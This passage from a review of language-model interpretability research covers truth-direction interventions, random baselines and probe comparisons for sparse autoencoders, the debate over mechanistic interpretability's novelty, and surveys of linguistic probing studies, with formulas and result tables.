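$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the plus and minus signs stand for true and false statements, and the star marks the changed run. If $PD$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises the latter to 0.3, the effect is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The table gives results for statements about Spanish words.

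| Text used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
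| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified these statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the smaller model, so accuracy was again a poor guide to what the network uses.

In the last row, a direction found without any true or false statements also changed many answers, which is a problem. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in these statements about Spanish words, so this test can hardly distinguish them. Repeating it on the negated versions, where the correlation is −0.89, would be more informative.

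### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that can be used to find candidate properties without labels. It turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the few latents that aren't zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. To check, they have a language model describe the texts in which a latent is active, then test whether the description predicts which tokens activate it in other texts.

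Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as a hidden state has numbers, with 32 active at once. At BERT-base's hidden-state size, that would be 49,152 latents.

They also trained autoencoders on copies of the models with random parameters. In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained network, though the gap was wider in small models. As a further control, they replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time, and the scores fell almost to chance.

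A random network can score well because it still gives different words different vectors. A latent that is active only on "store" is easy to describe, and no training is needed to produce it. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity on token $t$. If all the activity is on one token, $H$ is 0, and if four tokens share it equally, $H$ is 2. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the higher layers, so latents there responded to more than single words. In the random networks it generally stayed low.

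Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained networks repeats an earlier argument about probes. Hewitt and Manning had included an untrained network among the baselines for their structural probe, and Saphra and Wiegreffe mention even earlier studies, from 2018 and 2019, in which random embeddings sometimes seemed to contain more information than trained ones. The structural probe scored much higher on the trained network, whereas the autoencoder description scores often barely differed between the two. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are inadequate, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

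Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a different baseline, ordinary probes trained directly on hidden states. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and ran them mainly on Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with autoencoder probes added. An autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoders also did not help when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer, or when some labels were wrong.

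A convincing description of a latent can mislead. One latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms was responding specifically to the English words. Its AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) was 0.99 for detecting the phrase in English but 0.64 on French text.

An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that combine information from all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat ordinary ones in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. But this comparison gave the autoencoder probes more information, and the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. Hall Maudslay and colleagues made a similar point about structural probes by building a parser of the same size.

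Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point and note that probing is only one use of autoencoders. Their results still weaken the argument that because latents are easy to describe, they must be close to a model's real concepts.

### A separate field or a continuation

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from the usual method in that field, which was to highlight the pixels that most affected an answer. The aim was to find circuits, groups of connected components that together carry out a computation. Researchers who saw this as a separate programme could point to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", one attention head finds an earlier "A" and another attends to the "B" after it, so the model predicts "B". This describes a mechanism, whereas a head that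 links objects to verbs is only one component with a recognisable function. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that supporters of the new field defended it by arguing that such detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this was new for image models but largely continued existing work on language. Language researchers had already studied heads, neurons and layers, and sometimes intervened on them. Yet popular guides to mechanistic interpretability began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, and one guide credited activation replacement to a 2022 paper. In 2023 one researcher joked that it was time to "reinvent probing again", and Belinkov complained that a prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant research.

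Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked on the earlier studies of language models, so they aren't neutral observers, and much of their evidence of the quarrel comes from social media. But their case for continuity is strong for truth probes and the tests of autoencoders, which use the same methods and face the same objections as the BERT studies, though it is weaker for circuits. They also note that if "mechanistic" requires a causal explanation of what happens inside a network, the term excludes much of the work now called mechanistic. That definition would also include some interventions on BERT.

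The two groups have since moved closer. Kantamneni and colleagues cite amnesic probing and the work on misleading neurons in BERT. Some established language researchers now call their own work mechanistic, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to the money and students that the new field attracts.

### What became of the linguistic questions

Research on grammar continued, but most of it stayed with older models. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies of linguistic knowledge in language models, published up to August 2023. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but researchers had tested few of the possible pairings. They had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, RoBERTa on 42%, and newer models such as Llama-2 on almost none. About 74% of the studies used trained probes, 20% used fill-in-the-blank tests and about 3% used attention or other methods.

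The studies also rarely cited each other, with about one such citation for every ten from other papers. Because most of the citations came from other papers, the ratio can't support Waldis and colleagues' inference that other fields paid little attention to the subject. It does suggest that the newcomers weren't the only ones who cited poorly.

Researchers assembled 208 English datasets into a benchmark and ran linear probes on 59 models, checking the results with control tasks and description length. Larger models generally did better, and all models did better on word forms and syntax than on meaning, reasoning or discourse. Bidirectional models did better than those that read left to right. Even left-to-right models with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than bidirectional models with 110 million, the size of BERT-base.

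Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because left-to-right models must represent each word before processing the rest of the sentence. The benchmark also probes only the last layer, which is often not the best one for linguistic information. Waldis and colleagues interpret the scores as a model's unconscious knowledge of language, which is a strong conclusion to draw from what a linear probe can decode.

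The 2025 review by López-Otal and colleagues found the same reliance on BERT, though its selection rules may have exaggerated it. The reviewers included "BERT" among their search terms, dropped papers with fewer than three citations, and left out chatbots. Six people screened 876 of the about 5,580 search results. Since then, Li and Subramani, among others, have repeated the layer studies and structural probes on Llama and similar models.

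Some researchers are now using grammar to connect the newer methods. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that hidden states bind each word to a role, such as subject or object, and add up the results:

$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $\text{vec}$ writes the results as one long vector. $W$ and $b$ are learned. The sentences "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" then get different vectors, although they contain the same words.

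For sentences of this form, the formula explained over 90% of the variation in the sentence vectors of ModernBERT, a recent model of BERT's type, and over 60% in three generative models. Zhang and McCoy also used it to derive linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation replacement, with results comparable to those of the usual versions. But every sentence had the same pattern, with the subject second and the object last, so the roles could be positions in the sentence rather than grammatical functions.
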